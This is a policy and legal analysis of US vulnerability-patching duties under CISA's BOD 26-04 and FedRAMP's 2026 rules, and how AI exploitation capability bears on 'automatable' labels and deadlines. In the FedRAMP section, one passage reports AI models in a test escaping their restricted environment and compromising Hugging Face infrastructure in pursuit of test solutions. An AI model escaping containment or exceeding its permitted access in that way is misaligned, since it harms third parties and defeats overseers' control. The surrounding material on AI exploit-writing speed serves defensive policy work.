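# Legal duties that depend on what AI systems could exploit

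## What it means for a legal duty to depend on what an attacker could do

Some computer-security rules impose a duty only once someone judges that an attack is feasible. The duty may be to repair software within a set number of days, or to put safeguards around an AI model before releasing it. The condition that creates a legal duty is called its trigger, and most triggers are events that have already happened, such as an accident or a sale. When the trigger is a judgment about what an attacker could do, the judgment can be wrong from the start, or become wrong once attackers have better tools.

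The main current cases are American. On 10 June 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber defense agency, issued *BOD 26-04* (2026), a Binding Operational Directive on how fast federal civilian executive agencies must fix flaws in their systems. The directive is compulsory but does not cover national security systems. Agencies must start meeting its deadlines on 7 December 2026. FedRAMP, the US government's certification scheme for cloud services, had planned to make its own new rules on flaws mandatory in June 2027. Six days after the directive, FedRAMP (2026) announced that it would make them mandatory on 7 December 2026 instead.

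### Flaws, exploits and patches

US law defines a security vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help someone defeat the controls protecting a system. FedRAMP (2026) adopts this definition for its cloud rules. It covers weak passwords and badly configured servers as well as programming mistakes. Because the definition includes anything that "could" help an attacker, every vulnerability involves a possible attack. Rules with triggers also require a judgment about how real that possibility is.

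Suppose someone discovers a mistake in the part of an office computer's web browser that runs the small programs embedded in web pages, and a specially written page could use it to take over the browser. The mistake is a vulnerability, or flaw. Once it is public, it normally has a CVE, a shared identifier for that flaw. A web page that actually carries out the takeover is an exploit. The browser's maker writes a corrected version, the patch, which protects the office only after each computer has installed it and restarted the browser. A patch deadline is the date by which a rule, or the office's own policy, requires every computer to have done both.

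The patch gap is the time between a patch becoming public and a given computer installing it. The gap is dangerous because attackers can compare the old version of the software with the new one to work out what was wrong, as Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, a study by staff of the AI company Anthropic. Even well-run software has a gap. For the 18 Firefox patches in that study, a median of 19 days passed between the fix and the release that carried it to users. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft update service that Xiao and colleagues treat as a fast case, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organization's devices and forces a restart only on day 11.

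### Three kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is an observed attack that used the flaw. CISA has listed such flaws since 2021 in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, and whether a flaw is listed there is one of the four factors that set the deadline under the 2026 directive. Because the evidence records a past event, later developments cannot make it untrue. But the duty begins only after there is at least one victim, and an attack that nobody detects never triggers it.

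A forecast about a flaw can start the duty earlier. One test under CISA's directive is whether a flaw is automatable, meaning that an adversary is "able to automate all the steps necessary to exploit the vulnerability". Cloud providers under FedRAMP must decide whether a flaw is a "likely exploitable vulnerability", roughly one that a likely attacker could reach and would likely exploit with harmful effect. CISA's test concerns what an adversary is able to do, while FedRAMP's definition also depends on who is likely to attack and what would probably result. An automatable flaw on a machine that no likely attacker can reach would fall outside FedRAMP's definition, and a flaw that takes a skilled intruder a week of manual work could meet it without being automatable.

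The remaining kind is a forecast that an AI model could do the exploiting. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs federal agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency then decides the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The forecast doesn't concern a particular flaw, and the evidence for it is a capability evaluation, a test of what the model can do. The consequences fall on the model's developer rather than the owner of a vulnerable system. Under this order the developer's participation is voluntary, so crossing the threshold allows the developer to cooperate with the government but imposes no duty on it.

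The two forecasts are connected because whether attackers can automate the exploitation of a flaw depends on their tools, and an AI model is one such tool. A new model can therefore change the answer for thousands of flaws at once, although the software that contains them stays the same.

### The two errors and what they cost

A forecast can produce a false negative, where someone judges a dangerous flaw or model harmless, or a false positive, where someone judges a harmless one dangerous. FedRAMP's term "false positive vulnerability" is narrower and covers only a reported flaw that is not actually present in exploitable form, for instance because the vulnerable code never runs. An observed-event trigger produces few false positives and many false negatives, because every flaw counts as harmless until there is proof of an attack.

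How much each error matters depends on what hurrying costs and what it prevents. Let *p* be the probability that attackers exploit the flaw on a given system during the days that hurrying would save, *L* the loss if they do, and *C* the extra cost of patching now instead of on the ordinary schedule. Hurrying pays when

*p* × *L* > *C*,

or, put differently, when *p* is greater than *C* / *L*.

Suppose an agency runs a public web server and normally installs patches at a monthly maintenance session. Patching within three days instead would cost an extra $20,000 in overtime, rushed testing and interrupted service. A break-in would cost $2 million. Hurrying is worth the cost if the chance of exploitation in the days saved is above $20,000 / $2,000,000, or 1%. For a flaw with a 3% chance, the expected loss from waiting is $60,000, so hurrying leaves the agency $40,000 better off on average. For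 a flaw with a 0.4% chance, the expected loss from waiting is $8,000, so hurrying leaves it $12,000 worse off on average. Failing to hurry for the first flaw (a false negative) costs as much as hurrying for a little over three flaws like the second (false positives).

Even so, treating every flaw as urgent would be wasteful, because harmless flaws far outnumber dangerous ones. The notes to FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) state that most flaws found by scanners are not likely to be exploitable. Suppose the agency has 1,000 flaws on similar servers, 20 with a 3% risk and 980 with a 0.4% risk. Rushing all the fixes costs $20 million and prevents expected losses of about $9 million. Rushing only the 20 riskiest costs $400,000 and prevents $1.2 million, a gain of $800,000. If the agency misses five of those 20 and wrongly flags 50 of the other 980, or about 5%, it loses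 that entire gain, $200,000 from the misses and $600,000 from the false alarms.

False positives do more harm than this calculation suggests, because staff who rush a harmless patch are not working on a dangerous one. But much of the loss from a break-in falls on people whose records the agency holds, so an agency that counted only its own losses would set its dividing line too high. This is a large part of the case for having a legal duty. Rushing a patch also achieves little if the attacker gets in before even the earlier deadline. CISA's directive (2026) addresses this by requiring agencies, in certain cases, to check whether an intruder got in before the patch was installed.

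Rule-makers can also decide in advance which kind of error they prefer. FedRAMP requires cloud providers to assume that attackers can automate the exploitation of a flaw unless the provider has evidence to the contrary. This presumption leads to more false positives about whether exploitation can be automated, in exchange for fewer false negatives.

The same comparison applies to AI models, but the quantities are larger and harder to estimate. Releasing a dangerous model could expose many systems to attack at once. Holding back a harmless or useful one deprives defenders of a tool for finding flaws in their own systems.

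### Why forecasts became pressing in 2026

Anthropic faced that choice in the spring of 2026. On 7 April it announced that it did not plan to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), it instead gave the model to 11 partner organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable. The company's stated reason was that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned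 in its internal testing by the model's ability to turn flaws into components of an attack and join these into a complete one.

Anthropic, a private company, based the restriction on a forecast about its own AI model, two months before the executive order gave the government a process for making such forecasts. It intended the restriction to be temporary and aimed to release models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. By 2 June the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) extended access to about 150 more organizations. In October the company opened a program with three tiers of access for security professionals who qualify.

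For patch deadlines, the important change was how quickly a patch could be turned into an exploit. In the cases defenders remember best, attackers needed weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the patch, and a public exploit for the Citrix Bleed flaw of 2023 took about two weeks to appear. Xiao and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn eight of their 18 Firefox patches into working exploits in roughly 12 hours. An attacker with a working exploit must still find targets and avoid detection. But if an attack can follow the patch within a day, a duty that begins when someone observes an attack gives defenders much less time.

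Defenders were slow even before this. Organizations had fully remediated only 26% of the flaws in CISA's KEV catalog in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43. These figures come from the 2026 edition of Verizon's annual data breach study, which covers the year to October 2025, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. The data covers more than 13,000 organizations, nearly all of which must have been free to set their own deadlines, since CISA's directives bind only federal civilian agencies. Their workload also grew, with the median number of KEV-listed flaws that an organization needed to patch rising from 11 to 16.

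These numbers document slow patching of the flaws for which the warning was strongest, because attackers were known to be using them. They don't show an effect of AI, since the data predate the surge in attackers' use of AI to find flaws, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), can be read as attributing them to AI. It reports that software flaws were the way in for 31% of breaches, ahead of stolen credentials for the first time, "with AI accelerating attacks from months to hours".

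This makes forecasts more attractive and harder to use. A deadline based on a forecast can start before anyone is attacked, but each urgent forecast adds to a list of fixes that most organizations already fail to finish. A forecast-based rule is likely to help only if it also lets organizations postpone less urgent fixes. CISA designed its directive to require fast remediation of high-risk flaws and allow deferral of the rest.

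### Whether any trigger mentions AI

No binding rule found so far refers to AI in setting a deadline for fixing flaws. CISA's directive mentions AI in its background section, where the agency warns that attackers' use of it may shorten the time between a patch and an attack, but not in the four questions that determine urgency. FedRAMP's rules on evaluating flaws do not mention AI. Its definitions do mention generative AI, but in connection with evidence. Providers may not use generative AI output as a factual record of a system's state.

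The neutral word "automate" has the advantage of covering both AI agents and conventional attack scripts, so nobody has to establish which an attacker would use. But CISA asks what "an adversary" can do, and the Mythos restriction shows why that can be hard to answer. If a model can automate an attack but only vetted defenders can use the model, the answer depends on whether and how soon one expects adversaries to obtain something equivalent.

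Legal texts that do name AI attach other consequences to it. Executive Order 14409 applies its threshold directly to AI models, but it expressly authorizes no mandatory licensing or preclearance. It also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but that duty falls on prosecutors and follows an actual crime. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026 and effective from 1 January 2027, goes further by requiring large frontier AI developers to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft and tampering (Nee, *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*). That duty concerns attacks on an AI model, whoever or whatever carries them out.

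The closest wording so far is in Michigan's HB 4668, a bill that would require large AI developers to plan for four kinds of "critical risk". One is "a cyberattack conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose AI model. The security-policy blog Disclose.io, in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), examined the bill alongside nine other state bills and found that all ten regulate developers and none contains a safe harbor for security research done with AI. The blog's concern is that "assisted by" covers a researcher's use of a model to sort the results of a security scan, as well as the case a legislator may picture, in which a model helps someone take down a power grid.

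## The US federal patching directive and its question about automated exploitation

Under CISA's June 2026 directive, BOD 26-04, an agency may have 14 days or three to fix a flaw, depending on a yes-or-no label for whether an attacker could automate its exploitation. The label can shorten the deadline before anyone has seen an attack.

### Whom the directive binds

Federal law authorizes the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department includes CISA, to issue binding operational directives and requires federal agencies to comply with them. The directives do not apply to national security systems or to certain systems of the Department of War and the intelligence community.

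The duty covers any information system that a civilian agency uses or operates, or that someone else operates on its behalf, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. A contractor that runs such a system has no obligations under the directive unless its contract imposes them, but agencies must review their contracts for needed changes. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, predicts that contracting officers will start adding the requirements to contracts.

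Agencies had to update their policies immediately and their processes within 60 days. The patch deadlines take effect after 180 days, on 7 December 2026. Agencies must keep a continuous record of which of their machines outsiders can reach, because the deadline for patching a machine depends on whether outsiders can reach it.

### Four answers and sixteen combinations

CISA asks four questions about each flaw on each machine:

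- Exposure: can untrusted people reach the machine over a public network such as the internet?
- KEV status: is the flaw in CISA's KEV catalog?
- Automation: can an adversary automate every step needed to exploit the flaw?
- Technical impact: does exploitation give the attacker total control, or only partial control?

Each agency has to answer the question about exposure itself, because the answer depends on where it has put the machine. The other three questions are about the flaw, so CISA can answer them once for everyone.

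The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University, publishes the complete decision table in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*. Its 16 rows fit into a grid:

| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, not exposed | next upgrade | next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
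| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days + forensic check |
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days + forensic check | 3 days | 3 days + forensic check |

"Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the machine, which could be years away.

A flaw that CISA has not listed as exploited has a short deadline only on machines that outsiders can reach. An agency has 14 days to fix it there if it is automatable or gives an attacker total control, and three days if both are true. On other machines, the agency has at least 60 days.

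Several published summaries get the table wrong. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reported that the deadline depends on how many of the four criteria a flaw meets. This is right for flaws that meet three or four, which always have a three-day deadline. But when a flaw meets only one, the deadline depends on which one: 14 days for KEV status, 60 days for exposure or automation, and the next upgrade for total control. *BOD 26-04 Makes Exploitability the Priority Signal*, by the security company Synack, lists the forensic check for every KEV flaw that gives total control. The CERT/CC table requires the check for such a flaw only if it is also automatable or on an exposed machine.

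The forensic check looks for an intruder who got in before the patch. According to Inside Privacy, CISA's Implementation Guidance sets a timetable for the check that starts when CISA adds the flaw to the catalog. Staff should determine the scope of the problem within two hours. Within 24 hours, they should save any data a computer would lose when switched off, and only then install the patch. A report on whether anyone broke in is due within 72 hours.

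#### A worked example

Suppose an agency runs a file-transfer server on the public internet. A newly published flaw would let an intruder take complete control of it, and CISA has not listed the flaw in the KEV catalog. The deadline then depends only on whether the flaw is automatable. The agency has three days if it is and 14 if it is not. If the period starts on Monday 7 December 2026, the deadline is Thursday 10 December for an automatable flaw, instead of Monday 21 December.

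The agency could also take the server off the internet. An automatable flaw would then have a 60-day deadline, and a non-automatable one could wait for the next upgrade. The directive allows this because its deadlines change with the facts.

Changing the automation answer from no to yes shortens the deadline in six of the eight possible pairs. Both exceptions involve flaws already in the KEV catalog, so the automation forecast matters most for flaws with no official record of an attack.

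### The directives it replaced

BOD 26-04 revokes two older directives, ExecutiveGov reports. One of them, BOD 19-02, applied to systems accessible from the internet and relied on severity scores. The usual scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates a flaw by its technical properties, such as whether an attacker needs a password and how much damage is possible. A high score is weak evidence that anyone will attack, and flaws with modest scores can still be dangerous. In *KEVology*, Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalog at CISA and now works for the security company runZero, analyzed all 1,488 entries in the catalog as of 14 January 2026. He found that about 16% of these exploited flaws had only a medium severity rating and nine were rated low, so a rule limited to high and critical ratings would have missed roughly one in six.

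BOD 22-01, issued in 2021, created the KEV catalog and required agencies to patch flaws once exploitation had been observed. Each entry had the same due date for every agency, whether or not the affected machine was exposed to the internet. For 66% of entries the date was 21 days after listing, and only 16 entries ever had less than a week. The new table gives every listed flaw a deadline of either three or 14 days. Under BOD 22-01, agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

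The catalog is still one of the four inputs, so its gaps can affect patching deadlines. Under BOD 22-01, a flaw had to meet four conditions for listing: a CVE number, evidence of exploitation that CISA accepted, relevance to federal civilian interests, and a reasonable way to fix or contain the problem. An exploited flaw with no practical remedy therefore stayed out. Beardsley's example is the Windows flaw known as BlackLotus, for which the National Security Agency has published a guide to countermeasures that take some effort and expertise. A flaw that is "Not in KEV" may therefore have been exploited but failed one of the other conditions. For such a flaw, only the automation and impact labels can shorten the deadline on an exposed machine. The Wiley Rein alert criticizes CISA's guidance for not addressing flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them, or flaws without a patch.

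### How an analyst decides that a flaw is automatable

The automation question comes from Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method developed at Carnegie Mellon that replaces a numerical severity score with a short series of questions. Under SSVC, a flaw is automatable if attackers can *reliably* automate four steps of an attack. CERT/CC's *Automatable (SSVC)* gives a possible obstacle for each:

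- Reconnaissance is finding vulnerable machines. Attackers may be unable to search for the vulnerable component over a network.
- Weaponization is preparing an attack that will work on the target. This may require "human direction for each target".
- Delivery is getting the attack to the machine. Widely used security settings may block the route.
- Exploitation is making use of the flaw. Protections that are on by default may make this unreliable, for example by placing a program's data at unpredictable locations in memory.

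One effective obstacle to automated exploitation is enough for a "no". In its own guide to the method, CISA (2022) suggests asking what prevents the flaw from being "wormable", meaning that a program could use it to spread by itself from machine to machine. A login requirement usually prevents this. But if a second unpatched flaw lets the attacker easily get an account, the login no longer stops them and the answer can change to "yes".

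The two guides differ slightly on flaws that let an attacker run commands remotely. CERT/CC expects a "yes" for all of them, while CISA expects one only if the attacker needs no login. An analyst following CERT/CC could therefore put a flaw that requires a login to exploit in the three-day tier, while one following CISA would allow 14 days.

CERT/CC's *Gathering Information about Automatable* allows an analyst to answer "yes" based on a plausible sketch of how an attacker would automate each step. The sketch can be pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, and the analyst does not need a working attack. A "no" means that the analyst could not sketch such a path with the information available at the time, not that automation is impossible. Because the label records one analyst's judgment at one time, it takes little work to produce but depends on how much that analyst knows about current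 attack tools.

The answer on automation also describes how the software is usually set up, which may differ from the agency's own setup. CERT/CC gives the example of a service that is properly configured on two million machines and exposed by mistake on two. Finding those two does not count as automatable. If one of them belongs to a federal agency, the agency must answer "yes" on exposure, but the general label for automation remains "no". For an unlisted flaw that gives an attacker total control, the agency therefore has 14 days to patch instead of three.

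### Whether an AI agent counts as automation

An attacker could use an AI agent, a program in which a model plans and carries out a series of actions, to examine each server, adjust the attack to what it finds and move on to the next one without human help. Neither the SSVC definition nor CISA's 2022 guide specifies whether this counts as automation. CERT/CC mentions large language models elsewhere in its documentation, as tools for analyzing data about flaws. Inside Privacy's account of the Implementation Guidance covers how to respond to a possible break-in and includes no rule on AI agents.

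The wording favors counting the agent as automated exploitation. The obstacle at the weaponization step is the need for *human* direction, which the agent removes even though every target is different. The definition does not require an attacker to run identical code against every machine.

AI changes the "automatable" label when it takes over work that people would otherwise have to repeat for each target. Writing an exploit faster should not change the label. If a person needs a week to write a program that then works unaided on every vulnerable server, the flaw is already automatable. A model that writes the program in an hour makes the attack possible sooner, but the label should stay at "yes". CISA's guide complicates this slightly, because it includes the code an attacker must write among the factors that influence the answer.

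The main argument against counting the agent is the word "reliably", which appears in the SSVC definition but not in the directive's own question. Neither guide gives a success rate, so an analyst could reasonably call an agent unreliable if it breaks into 30 of every 100 servers it tries, even though that rate would alarm defenders. CISA's guide handles a similar problem better in its definition of technical impact, where a small chance of total control counts as "partial" only if the attacker cannot reasonably make enough attempts to succeed. If CISA applied the same test to automation, an agent that often fails but can easily try again would count.

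The better reading is therefore "yes" for an agent that needs no human direction and can tolerate failed attempts. But two analysts could give opposite answers about the same agent without contradicting either guide, and the resulting patching deadlines for an exposed server could differ by 11 days.

### How many flaws have a label

CISA publishes its answers through its *Vulnrichment* project, which adds labels for exploitation, automation and technical impact to the public record of a CVE. In two of the project's examples, CISA marked CVE-2024-34974 as automatable with partial impact and CVE-2024-35057 as not automatable with total impact. It knew of no exploitation of either at the time. If neither has since entered the KEV catalog, both have a 14-day deadline on an exposed machine. On an internal machine, the automatable flaw has a 60-day deadline, while the other can wait for the next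 upgrade.

The directive states that CISA publishes these answers "for every CVE ID" through services such as Vulnrichment. On the day of the directive's release, *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* put the actual coverage at 45.8%. Patrick Garrity, who wrote it, works for VulnCheck, which sells its own labels and advertises 90% coverage, so the company has a commercial interest in pointing out the gap.

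Other figures support the count. Tenable, a competing security vendor, analyzed the full Vulnrichment collection and found just over 154,000 labelled CVEs. A public tally by 7h3ram (2026), in *threatbook*, listed a total of 347,296 CVEs on 30 April 2026, which would put the labelled share at about 44%. According to its own description, the project labels only "new and recent CVEs", which explains the shortfall. CISA's claim may be close to the truth for flaws published since the project began in 2024, but it is wrong for the archive as a whole.

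Agencies that run older software must therefore answer the automation and impact questions themselves for many of its flaws. CERT/CC recommends assuming "yes" on automation if nothing is known, and FedRAMP requires cloud providers to make a similar presumption. CISA's 2022 guide has no "unknown" option and instead uses the most reasonable assumption "based on prior events". For a ten-year-old flaw that nobody has exploited on a large scale, prior events suggest "no". That is weak evidence if large-scale exploitation didn't happen because each attack took too much skilled labor, and an AI agent can now do that work.

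### How accurate the labels are

VulnCheck also tested whether a simple formula could reproduce CISA's labels. The formula labels a flaw "yes" if attack complexity is low and an attacker can exploit it over a network without an account or any action by a victim. It excludes flaws that corrupt a program's memory. The formula agreed with 88.9% of CISA's "yes" labels and 92.3% of its "no" labels, according to Garrity in *Helping Enterprises & Governments Adopt Stakeholder Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*. When VulnCheck's staff checked the mismatches by hand, they often found inconsistencies in CISA's labels. CISA's labels compete with VulnCheck's own product, but anyone can repeat the comparison because the labels and most CVSS ratings are public.

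For AI, the high agreement matters more than the errors. The formula's inputs are all properties of the flaw, not of the attacker's tools. If CISA's analysts reach nearly the same answers as the formula, their labels probably depend mostly on those properties too. A new AI model that could reliably exploit memory-corruption flaws would then change the correct answer for many CVEs, but their labels would stay the same unless someone reviewed them. CISA accepts corrections, and in *Unlocking Vulnrichment*, Beardsley, then a section chief at the agency, invited users to report mistakes on the project's public page.

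Tenable reports that 61% of actively exploited flaws "cannot be automated", but this is the share that CISA labels as not automatable. Beardsley's analysis of the KEV catalog offers a rough check from public data. He found that 483 of the 1,488 entries, or 32%, let an attacker do serious damage to a system's data or software over a network, with no login and no action by the victim. His filter uses CVSS ratings instead of SSVC labels and is stricter in one respect, because a flaw can be automatable without causing serious damage. The two results are still close enough to make Tenable's figure believable. Many of the remaining flaws need a victim to open a malicious web page, or help an intruder who already has some access.

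The SSVC label records whether attackers can exploit a flaw automatically, so a flaw can be correctly labelled "no" even if a spy spent a week using it to break into one ministry. The 61% is therefore not an error rate. Finding the false negatives would require counting the flaws labelled "no" that attackers later exploited automatically.

The label alone, however, only weakly predicts which flaws attackers will use, though it does contain some information. Tenable calculated that taking machines off public networks would move 76.7% of labelled CVEs into the deferral tier. If that tier is the "next upgrade" outcome, those CVEs must all be non-automatable, so at most about 23% of labelled flaws are automatable, compared with 39% of exploited ones. Automatable flaws are therefore overrepresented among exploited flaws, although they are still a minority. Part of the difference could be because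 analysts sometimes already know about an attack when they choose the label.

The technical impact question makes up for some of this weakness. Tenable found that 83% of exploited flaws give total control. That leaves 17 of every 100 that don't, so at least 44 of the 61 labelled "no" give total control. Those 44 would have had a 14-day deadline on an exposed machine even before CISA listed them, but could have waited for the next upgrade on an internal one.

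### Whether agencies can meet the deadlines

Before issuing the directive, CISA tested the scheme on data from one large agency. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told reporters that 1% of the agency's vulnerabilities fell into the three-day tier and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop. The remaining 39% must have had deadlines of 14 or 60 days. At those rates, an agency with 50,000 open flaws would have 500 to fix urgently and 30,000 it could postpone. Butera argues that postponing the less urgent fixes gives staff time for the urgent ones.

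The security company Zafran reports a comparable figure in *BOD 26-04 Gets Prioritization Right, But It's Only Half the Answer*, where one finding in 200 in its customers' data needed a fix within three days. Both numbers suggest that the urgent tier is a small share of all flaws, though one agency and one vendor's customers are limited evidence for predicting the workload of more than a hundred agencies.

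Beardsley expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and wrote in a LinkedIn post, quoted by CyberScoop, that he was "dubious" that so many agencies could keep up with them. This is compatible with CISA's 1%, since a small share of a very long list can still mean urgent work every week. Tenable has identified more than 4,400 flaws that are automatable, give total control and have a public demonstration of an attack, but are not in the KEV catalog. It warns that each would move to the three-day tier if it were listed. That is correct for internal machines, where the deadline would fall from 60 days to three. Exposed machines already have a three-day deadline, so a listing would add only the forensic check.

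The Wiley Rein alert calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and notes that three days is feasible only if a patch or other remedy exists. CISA's guidance tells agencies to contact it about special cases in which a particular patch would be severely difficult to install. The trial figures count the flaws in each tier, not the hours needed to fix them, so it is hard to tell how often agencies will need to do this. Patching 500 identical office computers may take an afternoon, while testing a patch for a single old payment system that is risky to restart could take the full three days.

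## The US federal cloud rules, where the provider judges exploitability

Under BOD 26-04, CISA can answer three of the four questions that set an agency's patch deadline. When an agency uses a certified cloud service, the provider decides whether each flaw in the service is a likely exploitable vulnerability. For a serious flaw, that decision can change the recommended deadline from 64 days to four.

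### FedRAMP and its 2026 rules

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), part of the General Services Administration, certifies cloud services so that each agency doesn't have to examine them from scratch. An agency must still grant its own approval, called an Authorization to Operate, before using a service. About 660 services were certified in July 2026.

On 24 June 2026 FedRAMP released its Consolidated Rules for 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), they replace long guidance documents and FAQs with separate rules built around the words "must", "should" and "may". The rules sort services into four classes. Classes B, C and D correspond to the old Low, Moderate and High levels, and Class A is for providers that plan to move up later.

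The rules on flaws apply to both types of FedRAMP certification. The older type, Rev5, relies mainly on documented plans, while the newer 20x relies mainly on measured results. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027, but the AI company Perplexity became the first to earn a full Class C certification under 20x only in November 2026, according to Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*.

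### The definition, condition by condition

A flaw is a likely exploitable vulnerability if it meets three conditions in FedRAMP's definition:

- The provider has not fully mitigated it.
- A likely threat actor can reach it.
- A likely threat actor who knows about it would likely gain unauthorized access, disrupt the service or do other harm by exploiting it.

The condition about mitigation lets a provider change whether a flaw counts as exploitable without installing a patch. FedRAMP defines remediation as eliminating a flaw, and full mitigation as leaving it in place but making either the likelihood of exploitation or the impact negligible. Switching off the vulnerable feature could count as full mitigation.

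Under the condition about reach, a likely threat actor could be a stranger on the internet, a customer's employee with a valid login, or an intruder who already controls a neighboring machine. FedRAMP does not list likely threat actors, so the provider has to decide who would want to attack its service. For example, a foreign intelligence agency is a more obvious candidate for a service that stores diplomatic records than for one that books meeting rooms.

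The condition about harm assumes that the attacker already knows about the flaw, so a provider cannot treat the condition as unmet just because the flaw is obscure. This is in some tension with one of the eight factors that FedRAMP separately recommends providers consider, which is how easily an attacker could become aware of the flaw. The definition should take precedence, since FedRAMP requires providers to follow its definitions precisely and only recommends the factors.

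These conditions use the word "likely" three times, and FedRAMP defines it as "a reasonable degree of probability based on context", without a number. The condition about harm seems to concern whether an attack would succeed, not how often anyone will attempt one. A flaw with a 3% chance of attack this month could still count as "likely exploitable" if an attacker who tried would probably get in. So the label is not an estimate of the probability *p* in the earlier comparison of costs.

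Under a note to the definition, likely exploitable flaws include at least those that "an automated unauthenticated system can exploit over the internet", where "unauthenticated" means not logged in. The provider does not need to consider who the likely attackers are for these flaws.

An AI agent that attacks without human help easily fits this wording. FedRAMP does not define "automated", and words it leaves undefined have their ordinary meaning. The same question is harder under CISA's labels because they include the word "reliably", which the note does not.

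### The presumption that attackers can automate the attack

After CISA issued its directive, FedRAMP added a rule called "Assume It's Automatable" (VER-EVA-AIA), under which providers presume that exploitation of a vulnerability can be automated unless there is "evidence proving otherwise." FedRAMP (2026) says this goes beyond the directive, which requires an evaluation of automation but no particular starting assumption.

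The presumption has the most effect when combined with the minimum case. If an attacker can exploit a flaw over the internet without logging in, the only remaining question in the minimum case is whether an automated system could do it. The presumption is that it could, so the flaw counts as likely exploitable unless the provider can prove that automation is impossible.

The provider can still avoid the "likely exploitable" label by showing, for example, that the malicious input never reaches the flaw, that the vulnerable code never runs, or that a mitigation has made the risk negligible. If an attacker needs a login, the minimum case doesn't apply and the provider has to work through the three general conditions. The presumption covers only automation, so most flaws can be presumed automatable without being likely exploitable.

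It also covers the many flaws that CISA has never labelled, such as mistakes in a provider's own code or badly configured servers, which may never receive a CVE. FedRAMP's rule defaults to "yes" when information is missing.

An incident in the summer of 2026 makes this default look reasonable. According to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026), AI models in a test involving OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and used unknown flaws to compromise parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models were looking for the solutions to their test. One incident is little evidence of how often such attacks succeed, but it shows that AI models can find and use flaws that no public list contains.

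### What could count as evidence against automation

FedRAMP does not specify what kind of evidence a provider needs or how long it remains valid. Because AI models improve from month to month, the best evidence is a fact about the service that would remain true even if attack tools got better.

Suppose an attack works only if someone presses a button on a device inside the provider's locked data center. The provider could keep the design documents and a test showing that the system rejects every request made without a button press. A more capable AI model would not change that result, but modifying the system could.

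In its June notice, FedRAMP accepts that a provider may mitigate a flaw to the point where attackers can no longer automate its exploitation. A filter that rejects every file of the vulnerable type is good evidence of this, because it blocks every variation of the attack. The evidence is much weaker if the filter only recognizes one known attack, since an AI agent could try thousands of variations.

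Failed attacks are even weaker evidence. A provider might report that no exploit is public, that its own testers failed, or that an AI model failed. Each result depends on the skill of a particular attacker at a particular time. A "no" label from CISA has the same limitation. None of these proves that automation is impossible, which is the rule's standard.

FedRAMP does not accept generative AI output as a factual record, so a provider cannot just ask an AI model whether a flaw is reachable and file the answer. A sensible reading would still allow a provider to let an AI agent attack a test copy of the service and keep the server's logs, because they record what happened independently of the model's account.

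A provider's record of its evaluation would be easiest to defend if it named the step that attackers cannot automate and explained why a better AI model would not help. If the explanation depends on current tools, the provider should repeat the evaluation. FedRAMP requires providers to evaluate flaws "persistently", but it sets no interval for reconsidering an earlier evaluation.

### The timeframe table

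The recommended time to act depends on the service's class, the exploitability label, whether the flaw is reachable from the internet, and an impact rating from N0 to N5, which the provider also assigns.

N5 means exploitation would have a debilitating effect on more than one agency. N4 means a debilitating effect on one agency or a disruptive effect on several, and N3 means a disruptive effect on one. N2 means a narrow effect, and N1 a minimal one. An effect is debilitating if it interrupts the service for most users or compromises most of the federal data in it. If the provider doesn't know the effect, it should assume the worst until someone proves otherwise.

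On 5 October 2026, FedRAMP added an N0 rating for flaws that are extremely unlikely to affect agencies, and clarified that providers should estimate the *likely* impact. Before then, the rating rule referred only to potential impact, which a cautious provider could have read as the worst case.

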